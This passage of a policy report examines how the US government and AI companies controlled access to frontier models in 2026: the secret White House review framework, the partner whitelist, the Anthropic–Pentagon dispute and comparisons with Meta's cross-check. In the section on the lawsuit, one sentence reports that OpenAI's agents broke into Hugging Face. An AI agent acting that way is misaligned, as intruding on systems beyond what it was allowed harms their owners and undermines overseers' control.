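Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws. On 12 June its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had unveiled days earlier. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of a non-profit's lawsuit to see the government's rules, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and officials had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality in that time.

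Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced limited releases. OpenAI said it was restricting its new GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that there were roughly 20 such customers and that OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of government approval should not become "the long-term default".

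Hours later, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 could return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version of Mythos. Fable was for the general public, and officials may worry more about millions of people using it than about a small group using the more dangerous Mythos.

Neither restriction lasted long. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). But officials kept clearing partners after both restrictions ended.

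Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." She was right that there was no process, at least in June, when the order had been in force for less than a month and the framework it called for did not yet exist.

### Officials begin choosing the recipients

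In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest models. The White House denied that it approved AI releases by private companies, according to a repost of the story (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government had to approve the partner lists for both Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and OpenAI's verified access for security work.

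Government records later supported CNBC's sources. In October the government gave Protect Democracy an index of documents it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that 28 of them are messages to AI companies identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access". The White House's denial may still be accurate, because clearing the customers who get a model early is different from approving the model's release, but it does not answer the question that CNBC's sources raised.

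Officials sent the first message on 25 June, the day before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their limited releases. The government's copy of the framework is dated 31 July, so officials spent five weeks clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. They sent a message every three days on average until 17 September, the date of the last one listed, so this was a continuing process rather than a single emergency decision.

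Constantin connected the approvals with Gold Eagle, a programme the White House announced on 14 July. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes how the June order led to it. Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. The order covers partner selection in a separate section, and officials had begun clearing partners almost three weeks before the Gold Eagle announcement. The two efforts may well share staff and members, but the government has not published Gold Eagle's members or terms either.

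### How voluntary the arrangement is

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. A legal analysis on Mondaq argues more cautiously that taking part may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

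The events of June support the cautious version. Any developer considering a refusal knows that the Commerce Department took a competitor's newest models off the market in an afternoon, under a law unrelated to the framework. OpenAI disliked the government's request but complied. There is no public case of a developer refusing to take part, so outsiders don't know what would happen to one that did. Licensing systems normally have a penalty for releasing a product without a licence, but this one has no such penalty, and the only precedent is the Commerce Department's action.

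### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, White House officials went through the finished framework with staff from selected companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Companies that weren't invited learned about it from the press.

Much of what the public knows comes from people who described the meetings to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the government's 30 days with the model, it has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several agencies take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. The government encouraged companies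 to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

The security rules are sensible. A government that holds every leading model for a month before release is an obvious target for spies, and AISI's test of Mythos 5 went wrong partly because nobody was watching the model. The vague definitions are more of a problem. Under the order, a classified benchmark was meant to settle which models count, so the companies may eventually get a clear answer. Until then, a developer slightly behind the leaders cannot tell whether its next model will need a month's review.

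Open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed this, and notes that open models did not yet match the best American products. That is a fair reason to leave them out for now. The government also cannot restrict a Chinese model that is already on thousands of computers, and the framework states that it does not restrict open models after release.

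But the exemption also covers the period before release, when a review would be most useful. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. An American company with a very capable model could therefore avoid the review by releasing it openly, which it could never undo. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to save 30 days. The loophole therefore matters little while the strongest models are closed, but it would matter a great deal if an open model caught up with them.

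### Getting onto the list

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America right now", but companies do not know how to get it. There is no public application form or list of requirements. By contrast, applicants to Anthropic's verification programme can check which certificates they need, and applicants to OpenAI's can fill in a form.

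The government keeps its partners' names secret because officials drew them from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. This is the best clue to how it selects partners. Customer lists are a practical source, because a partner needs an account with the developer to use the model, and the developer knows which customers have the staff and equipment for it. But an organisation's best route to the government's list may therefore be to buy from an AI company first.

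Suppose two firms each make control software for 500 water utilities. One is a large OpenAI customer, and the other runs a cheaper open model on its own computers. A flaw in either product would endanger the same number of towns, but officials notice only the first firm because it is on a customer list. The result is the same as if OpenAI had rewarded a good customer, even though nobody lobbied and no official did anyone a favour. Meta's cross-check lists were similarly biased towards parties the company already dealt with.

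Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become partners. Anthropic and OpenAI both run separate schemes for open-source maintainers, which may provide a route that outsiders cannot see. It is unknown whether officials clear those maintainers for early access to new models.

It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be partners. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and the United Kingdom, which did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026) quotes the reason as "Because they’re American companies" in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

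That request fits the order, which puts the US government ahead of everyone else. But the request gives one of the few public bodies able to test these models independently less time to do so before release. The US government has published neither its review method nor any results.

The US government has not published any measure of what early access achieves, such as the number of flaws partners have found or fixed. A partner's status has no known expiry date, and there is no known procedure for removing a partner that misuses a model.

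### The lawsuit and the campaign for publication

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, which works on threats to democratic government, asked four agencies for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September to speed up the response. It argued that each new model goes through the secret process within weeks of the last, so records released on the normal timetable would arrive too late to be useful. Its supporters included the editor of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication on technology and democracy, who filed the *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026).

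In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and within about six weeks the company and two independent evaluators had published detailed accounts of how it happened. The complaint also says that evaluators now working to prevent a repeat do not know whether the government's review tests for the same behaviour. As a result, they may be duplicating the government's work or missing a chance to explain why it should run such tests.

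The White House science office responded first, with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions, as reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms Gold Eagle's corporate members had received, the documents identifying partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

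More than 25 organisations from the left and the right had meanwhile written to the White House to ask for the framework's publication. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, first reported the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led. An agreement that month between the government and Protect Democracy seemed to promise some progress. Then, on 30 October, the government refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, lists 60 pages:

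| Withheld records | Number | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 1 | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and protection of internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 1 | 7 | 24 May | Protection of internal advice |
| Messages to AI companies identifying cleared partners | 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

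The draft order is the only document the government offered on its legal authority. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version, so it cannot show how officials justified what they did afterwards. The index lists no terms for Gold Eagle's members. There may be none in writing, or the agencies may not have found them.

As of early November there was no sign of a court ruling on the government's grounds, and the framework remained unpublished.

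### The case for secrecy

The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It did not publicly explain how, but parts of the argument are easy to reconstruct. As Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warned, organisations with early access are worth attacking, and a published list would help attackers choose targets. There is also a good reason to classify the threshold, because publishing the tests would show foreign governments which capabilities most worry the United States and could let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold.

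Commercial confidentiality is a weaker but valid reason. A bank may not want competitors to know which AI company it uses, and AI companies do not want to share their customer lists with each other.

These reasons apply much better to the names and the tests than to the framework. An attacker would not learn whom to target from seven pages on who may apply, who decides and how long the review takes, and the government could black out any sentences that might help one. Some of the names are already public, since Anthropic named 11 of its launch partners and BT announced its own membership. The European Union publishes the name of every trusted flagger, though a hotline for illegal content is a less attractive target than a company holding an unreleased model.

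The government's position has also shifted. On 3 August an unnamed White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework, saying that its being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. By October the government was withholding it under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. In either case, officials had already gone through it with staff from several companies, so they evidently objected only to certain outsiders knowing what it said.

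### Companies with influence over the rules

The coalition argues that secrecy favours the largest AI companies, because they can plan around rules that their competitors cannot read. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

The companies had influence before the preview too. The order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", which is reasonable for a voluntary scheme but gives the companies under review a say in how the review works. The order was also a scaled-back version of an earlier plan, with the government's exclusive review period cut from a proposed 90 days to 30. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs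 Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

This is better evidence of capture than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's own programmes. Companies pressed for a change, they had access to the person who could make it, and the policy moved in their direction. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires that the change hurt the public, which is much less certain. By the estimates that Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite, Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. If the government kept a model to itself for 90 days, it would use up 43% to 100% of that lead before other defenders could start. A 30-day review would use up 14% to 33%. Someone who cared only about defenders might therefore have made the same cut, although a month may be too short to test a model thoroughly.

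The treatment of open models raises similar suspicions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so it gains when open models spread. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open models. He met Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the week before the August meetings, and Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings themselves. Nvidia therefore had an opportunity to argue for the exemption, but this does not show that it did so or that officials would otherwise have decided differently.

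The big companies' gains are also easy to exaggerate, because the review applies to them, while the smaller developers that cannot read the rules will mostly be exempt. Companies about to reach the frontier have the best reason to complain, since they could become subject to a framework that their rivals helped write.

### Officials with influence over the companies

Officials who control early access can also use it to reward friends and punish critics, without issuing an order that anyone could challenge. Shortly after Trump signed the executive order, The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* pointed out that the order would give the administration a role in deciding who joined programmes like Anthropic's. Such favouritism would not strictly be capture, because the rule would serve the officials rather than the companies it constrains, but it would still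 harm companies that lost access.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026, for Protect Democracy) argues that the administration has a record of playing companies off against each other and retaliating against AI companies. Its main example is Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that, in a separate dispute over military use, a federal judge wrote that the government's measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic".

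Some evidence suggests that the June directive was part of the same quarrel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a worse relationship with the administration than OpenAI's leaders did. Anthropic lost two models already on the market, while OpenAI was able to negotiate before its launch. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

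Other evidence suggests that officials were worried about security, whether or not they judged the risk well. They restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, even though they were on much better terms with OpenAI. They let defenders use Mythos 5 again first, as one would expect if security was the motive. Lutnick told Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", and the last controls ended four days later. OpenAI may have been treated more gently simply because it had seen what happened to Anthropic and went to the government first.

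The public record does not settle the question, and because the process is secret, the next such case will be just as hard to judge. If a hospital chain criticised the administration and then failed to get the next model, officials might have dropped it out of spite, its security might have been poor, or the developer might have left it off the customer list. The chain would have no written criteria to compare itself with and no reasons to dispute. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and also for honest mistakes. The risk of honest mistakes deserves as much attention as the risk of corruption and abuse.

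### A standing fast lane for defenders

The June restrictions also exposed a practical weakness in having no list of vetted defenders ready. When Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline, it cut off the defenders along with everyone else, and they waited two weeks while officials and the company worked out who should have it back. With a list already in place, the government could have blocked the public and foreign users and left the defenders' access alone.

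The strongest argument for a permanent federal list is that vetting takes time and is better done before a new model is ready than afterwards. A standing list could also shorten the wait built into the order. If attackers are likely to get a comparable model after 90 days, and the government keeps the first 30 for itself, partners have 60 days to find and repair flaws. Giving a few partners access on the first day would give them all 90 days, but more people could then leak or steal the model before the government had finished testing it.

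The executive order already suggests that the list should serve more than large companies. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". These organisations are unlikely to be important customers for an AI company, so the government is better placed than the companies to include them. The 28 withheld messages would show whether it has done so.

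A permanent list would also carry the risks that Meta's did. Partners would stay on it after their staff, owners or security had changed, unless someone were assigned to recheck them. The government has the authority to recheck them and, unlike Meta or OpenAI, does not depend on them for revenue. So far it has not announced that anyone is responsible for doing this.

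## Looser terms of use for military customers

Before the June restrictions, Anthropic and the Trump administration had already fallen out over the terms on which the US armed forces used Claude. In most of the earlier cases, whoever granted an exemption could also withdraw it. Here the exempt customer, the US defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War), could punish Anthropic for refusing to waive more of its terms.

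### What Anthropic was willing to waive

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allows the company to adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges that the contract and the safeguards still limit the potential harm enough. Its example is foreign intelligence analysis by "carefully selected government entities". Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* mentions combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, domestic surveillance and the design or use of weapons stayed in place.

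Such an exception is reasonable because an intelligence agency may lawfully do things that would be crimes for a private detective. But Anthropic alone decided who qualified, and outsiders cannot check whether it selected agencies "carefully".

The defence department's terms allowed more than the published example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in August, gives the fullest account of them. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 the department's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target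 and launch a strike by itself.

Lin's ruling also describes how, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The refusals were ordinary false positives, and fixing them did not require Anthropic to give up any rule it considered essential.

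### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That autumn, during discussions about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

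Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was practical. It did not think Claude could do the job reliably, and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows uses that existing law was not written to address. Suppose the law lets an agency buy the location records of ten million Americans from a data broker. No team of analysts could read them all, so most of those people keep some privacy in practice. A model could go through every record and work out where each person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. A contract for all lawful uses would permit this, while Anthropic's terms would forbid it.

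The department said it had no such plans. Pentagon officials said that the two uses were already not permitted and that private companies could not dictate how the military used their systems, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) asks why the two sides fought over these uses if both were arguably unlawful. One plausible answer is that they disagreed about who would settle doubtful cases. Under the department's wording, its lawyers would make the first judgment, and a change in the law could permit a use that Anthropic still considered unsafe.

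The department also worried about relying on a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If his account is accurate, the offer was poor, because an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company to decide. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage restrictions.

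### From ultimatum to ban

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Lin, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without Anthropic's limits.

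Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

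Anthropic estimated that the threatened penalties, if imposed in full, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the most it could have earned from the $200 million contract.

The department's conduct makes the sabotage explanation hard to accept. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Michael had also written the four-page risk assessment behind the designation, although the department's rules assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence. By April the White House and Anthropic were discussing how they might work together on Mythos.

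### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement provision enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
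| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the measures | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

The April ruling concerned the other designation and did not undo the California injunction, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that it did. Lin recorded in August that the government had been obeying her injunction for more than five months.

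Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the department had misunderstood the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but neither side disputed that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides when to install it.

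The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) disagreed, noting that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, that these had sometimes stopped government users' tasks, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. On free speech, it held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for favouring AI regulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

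The disagreement is partly due to the difference between the laws, since it is easier to show that "any person" might interfere with a product than that an adversary might. But on the majority's reading, a company could become a supply chain risk by openly training its model to refuse certain requests, as most leading AI companies do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's words pointed to different threats.

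The courts also disagreed about motive, and Lin has the better evidence. Refusing a contract term can explain why a customer stops buying, but not why Hegseth told defence contractors to end their non-military business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for that order. The Washington judges were reviewing a narrower exclusion from the department's supply chain, so they could uphold it without defending the order.

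On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November. For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Lin ruled against the wider measures, which were the ban across federal agencies and the boycott by contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

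### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department just as Anthropic was losing its place, and accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* begins, "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". It adds that uses must be consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.

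OpenAI also announced three "red lines". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two concern the same uses as Anthropic's limits. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

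Whether that is true depends on how the red lines fit with the general permission. If they forbid only what the law already forbids, they put no further limit on "all lawful purposes". If they also forbid some lawful uses, the department gave OpenAI much of what it had denied Anthropic. The location records from the earlier example would be a good test. OpenAI's ordinary policy had the same ambiguity before this deal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* pointed out that the policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might allow monitoring that the law authorises.

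OpenAI relies more on technology than Anthropic did. It runs the models in the cloud behind its own safety software and does not install them on devices in the field, where they might control weapons. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the department as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just signed a deal with the customer Anthropic had lost. OpenAI asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

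OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more power to interfere than Anthropic's did. OpenAI can update the software that screens the department's requests while the system is in use, whereas Anthropic could not alter its model after handing it over. The department therefore chose the riskier design if its main fear was that a supplier might change a tool during a war.

Google and xAI held contracts with the same maximum value as Anthropic's, and Hegseth's January order applied to every company selling AI services to the department. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns.

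### What anyone can check on a classified system

Anthropic could not tell whether the department was keeping to the two limits, which were promises in a contract. It could not see the department's requests or the risk scores Claude Gov gave them. If an analyst had used Claude to track a million Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone had told the company.

The department, however, could check Anthropic's product thoroughly. The department and its cloud providers tested each new model before use, including on tasks like those it would perform in practice. In the other AI programmes, the company watches the customer for misuse, but here Anthropic could not inspect the department's work.

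OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running classifiers. That would be an improvement, but a classifier that checks one request at a time can't distinguish a request to summarise a suspect's movements in a lawful investigation from one of a million identical requests. It would have to look for patterns across many requests. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to keep its contract with the customer it is checking.

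The public can check even less. longform.social's review of the announcement found no public copy of a signed contract, no statement from the department presenting the same red lines as terms of the contract, and no description of which classified networks were involved. As with the White House framework, there is less reason to keep the rules secret than the details of how the military uses the model, and OpenAI has published some of the wording.

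### Whether a company should overrule a government

The case for the department is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic, so a company's preferences should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces can carry out. Thayer (2026) also argues, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be sure the technology will be available when they need it. Thayer filed a brief for the department in the Washington case, but the concern is legitimate, and it was stronger because the department had few alternatives. Early in the lawsuit, Fox News reported that Claude was the only commercial AI system approved for classified use.

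Anthropic accepted part of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell something has not overruled anyone if the customer can go elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the appeal hearing in May, saying that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

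The democratic argument therefore justifies ending the contract, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. It might also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, if the department could not trust the contractors to replace it. It does not justify banning Claude at agencies with no part in national security, or telling a contractor's accounting staff to stop using it.

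The argument also assumes that elected representatives have considered the use in question, but a use may be lawful only because they have not yet thought to forbid it. Congress has not decided, for example, whether the armed forces may use AI to build profiles of millions of Americans from records they can legally obtain. Some lawmakers have called for rules on the department's use of AI.

### Whether the first exemption led to the next demand

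The opposing interpretation is that Anthropic taught the department to expect exceptions. Much of the chronology fits this interpretation. Anthropic first published an exception for intelligence analysis, its terms later allowed offensive cyber operations, and it then offered to give up most of the remaining restrictions. The department still demanded that it give up the last two. The limits Anthropic defended in 2026 were also narrower than those in its published exception. The ban on designing or using weapons now covered only lethal autonomous warfare, and the ban on domestic surveillance covered only mass surveillance of Americans.

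The department's new policy explains its demand for further exceptions better than Anthropic's earlier exceptions do. Hegseth's January order covered all AI contracts, so a company that had never made an exception would have faced the same demand. Lin's detailed account of the negotiations also does not mention any official citing the earlier exceptions as a reason for further ones.

The earlier exemptions probably gave each side more to lose. They helped bring Claude into classified work, so the department came to depend on it, and Anthropic acquired a large customer with the power to damage the rest of its business. They also made it harder for Anthropic to argue that its usage policy was the same for everyone. By 2026 it had to defend two particular limits on their merits. It had some success, since even Hegseth called its concerns understandable.

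The evidence of capture is stronger here than in the companies' programmes for security professionals, because the customer pressed for waivers, Anthropic offered most of them, and the lawsuit made the correspondence public. But Anthropic refused the waivers it thought would defeat its policy's purpose, and there is no public evidence that giving up the other restrictions led to harm. OpenAI's case is harder to judge, because the company accepted the department's wording but kept red lines on the same subjects.

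The Washington ruling may make future refusals less likely. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but more than a hundred of its business customers had already contacted it, worried about how the government's measures would affect them. A smaller company with one large government contract might be unable to keep even two limits.

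## Which safeguards carry over to AI access

In December 2022, the Oversight Board gave Meta 32 recommendations for fixing cross-check. Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, refused five and left one under assessment. Three years later, at the end of 2025, Meta still listed eight as in progress, including three it had accepted in full.

Most of the Board's ideas also suit AI access, and some would work better there than on a social network. But the Board was writing about posts, and requests to an AI model differ from posts in ways that change what safeguards have to do.

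### How a prompt differs from a post

Because posts are public, outsiders can sometimes catch a platform enforcing its rules unequally. Millions of people saw Neymar's video, and anyone who knew the rules could ask why it was still up. But a request to an AI model is normally visible only to the customer and the provider. If an employee of an approved testing firm asks for an exploit to use on a stranger's server, no outsider can report it. The server's owner may discover the break-in but will rarely learn whether a model helped, or which one.

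Two of the Board's recommendations have no equivalent in AI access, because a prompt has no audience to view or report it. The Board wanted Meta to warn people who reported a listed account's post that special procedures applied, and to publish how many views violating posts received while awaiting review, but Meta refused both.

The provider can log every request with the account, the time and the answer. Those logs would let it compare how it treats different partners, a comparison Meta told the Board it lacked good data to make. But the logs have gaps, because some customers have data-retention exemptions and Anthropic could not see what the defence department asked Claude on classified systems.

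Harm from AI access is also harder to undo. When Meta removes a post after five days, it still prevents later views, but an AI customer can copy an exploit in seconds and keep it after losing access. An AI agent can do damage itself before anyone reads the log.

Finally, the AI lists are much shorter than Meta's. Meta had about 660,000 entries in 2021, while OpenAI's programme had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September 2026 and the federal list reportedly has about 100 partners. An AI company may be able to afford checks that Meta considered too expensive.

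| Safeguard | Meta's answer to the Board | Present state in AI access | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria and open application | Criteria in part, applications refused | Anthropic's verification programme has both; OpenAI takes applications | Unchanged |
| Selection kept apart from sales and government relations | In part | No programme has shown that it does this | With changes |
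| A second approver | In part, but without the second approver | The government joins some of Anthropic's decisions | Unchanged for the higher tiers |
| Expiry and yearly re-checks | In part, later marked complete | OpenAI's terms and the federal list have no known expiry date | With changes |
| Removal after violations | In part | OpenAI and Anthropic can remove partners at their discretion | With changes |
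| Holding back severe cases during review | In full | Anthropic bans some uses in every tier | With changes |
| Published error and misuse rates | In part, with the measure of harm refused | No programme is known to publish them by tier | With changes |
| Outside audit and appeal | Appeals partly or fully accepted | Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply | With changes |

### Public criteria and open application

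The Board asked Meta to publish clear criteria for its lists and to let anyone who met them apply, with no preference for officials. Meta agreed to describe its categories in more detail but not to publish all the specific criteria, saying that full criteria would help people manipulate the system and be hard to keep up to date. It refused to take applications because it expected bad actors to "target, game, and compromise" the programme and thought that sorting good applications from bad would take staff away from building and auditing the lists.

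These reasons for secrecy should apply more strongly to AI programmes, because a fraudster has more to gain from getting into one. A place on Meta's list gives a post a few extra days, while a place in Anthropic's Red Team tier gives access to a model that writes exploits. Anthropic nevertheless publishes its requirements and takes applications. It can do so because it asks for evidence that is hard to fake. A fraudster may read that a firm needs two certified testers and forge the certificates, but Anthropic can check them with the issuer. Meta's worry about manipulation is more convincing for criteria that people can easily fake, such as follower counts.

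Meta's worry about workload is also reasonable, since high demand has slowed Anthropic's Red Team decisions. Meta has far more users than Anthropic has applicants, and it is harder to verify that someone is a journalist than that a firm holds an accreditation. But a company with a long queue would do better to hire more reviewers or open applications to one group at a time than to rely entirely on its own staff to notice who deserves protection. That reliance is how Meta's lists came to favour people it already knew.

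Meta offered instead to consult civil society groups, including the members of its Trusted Partner programme, which covered 113 countries. That would help, but a journalist unknown to both Meta and its partners would still have no way to be included.

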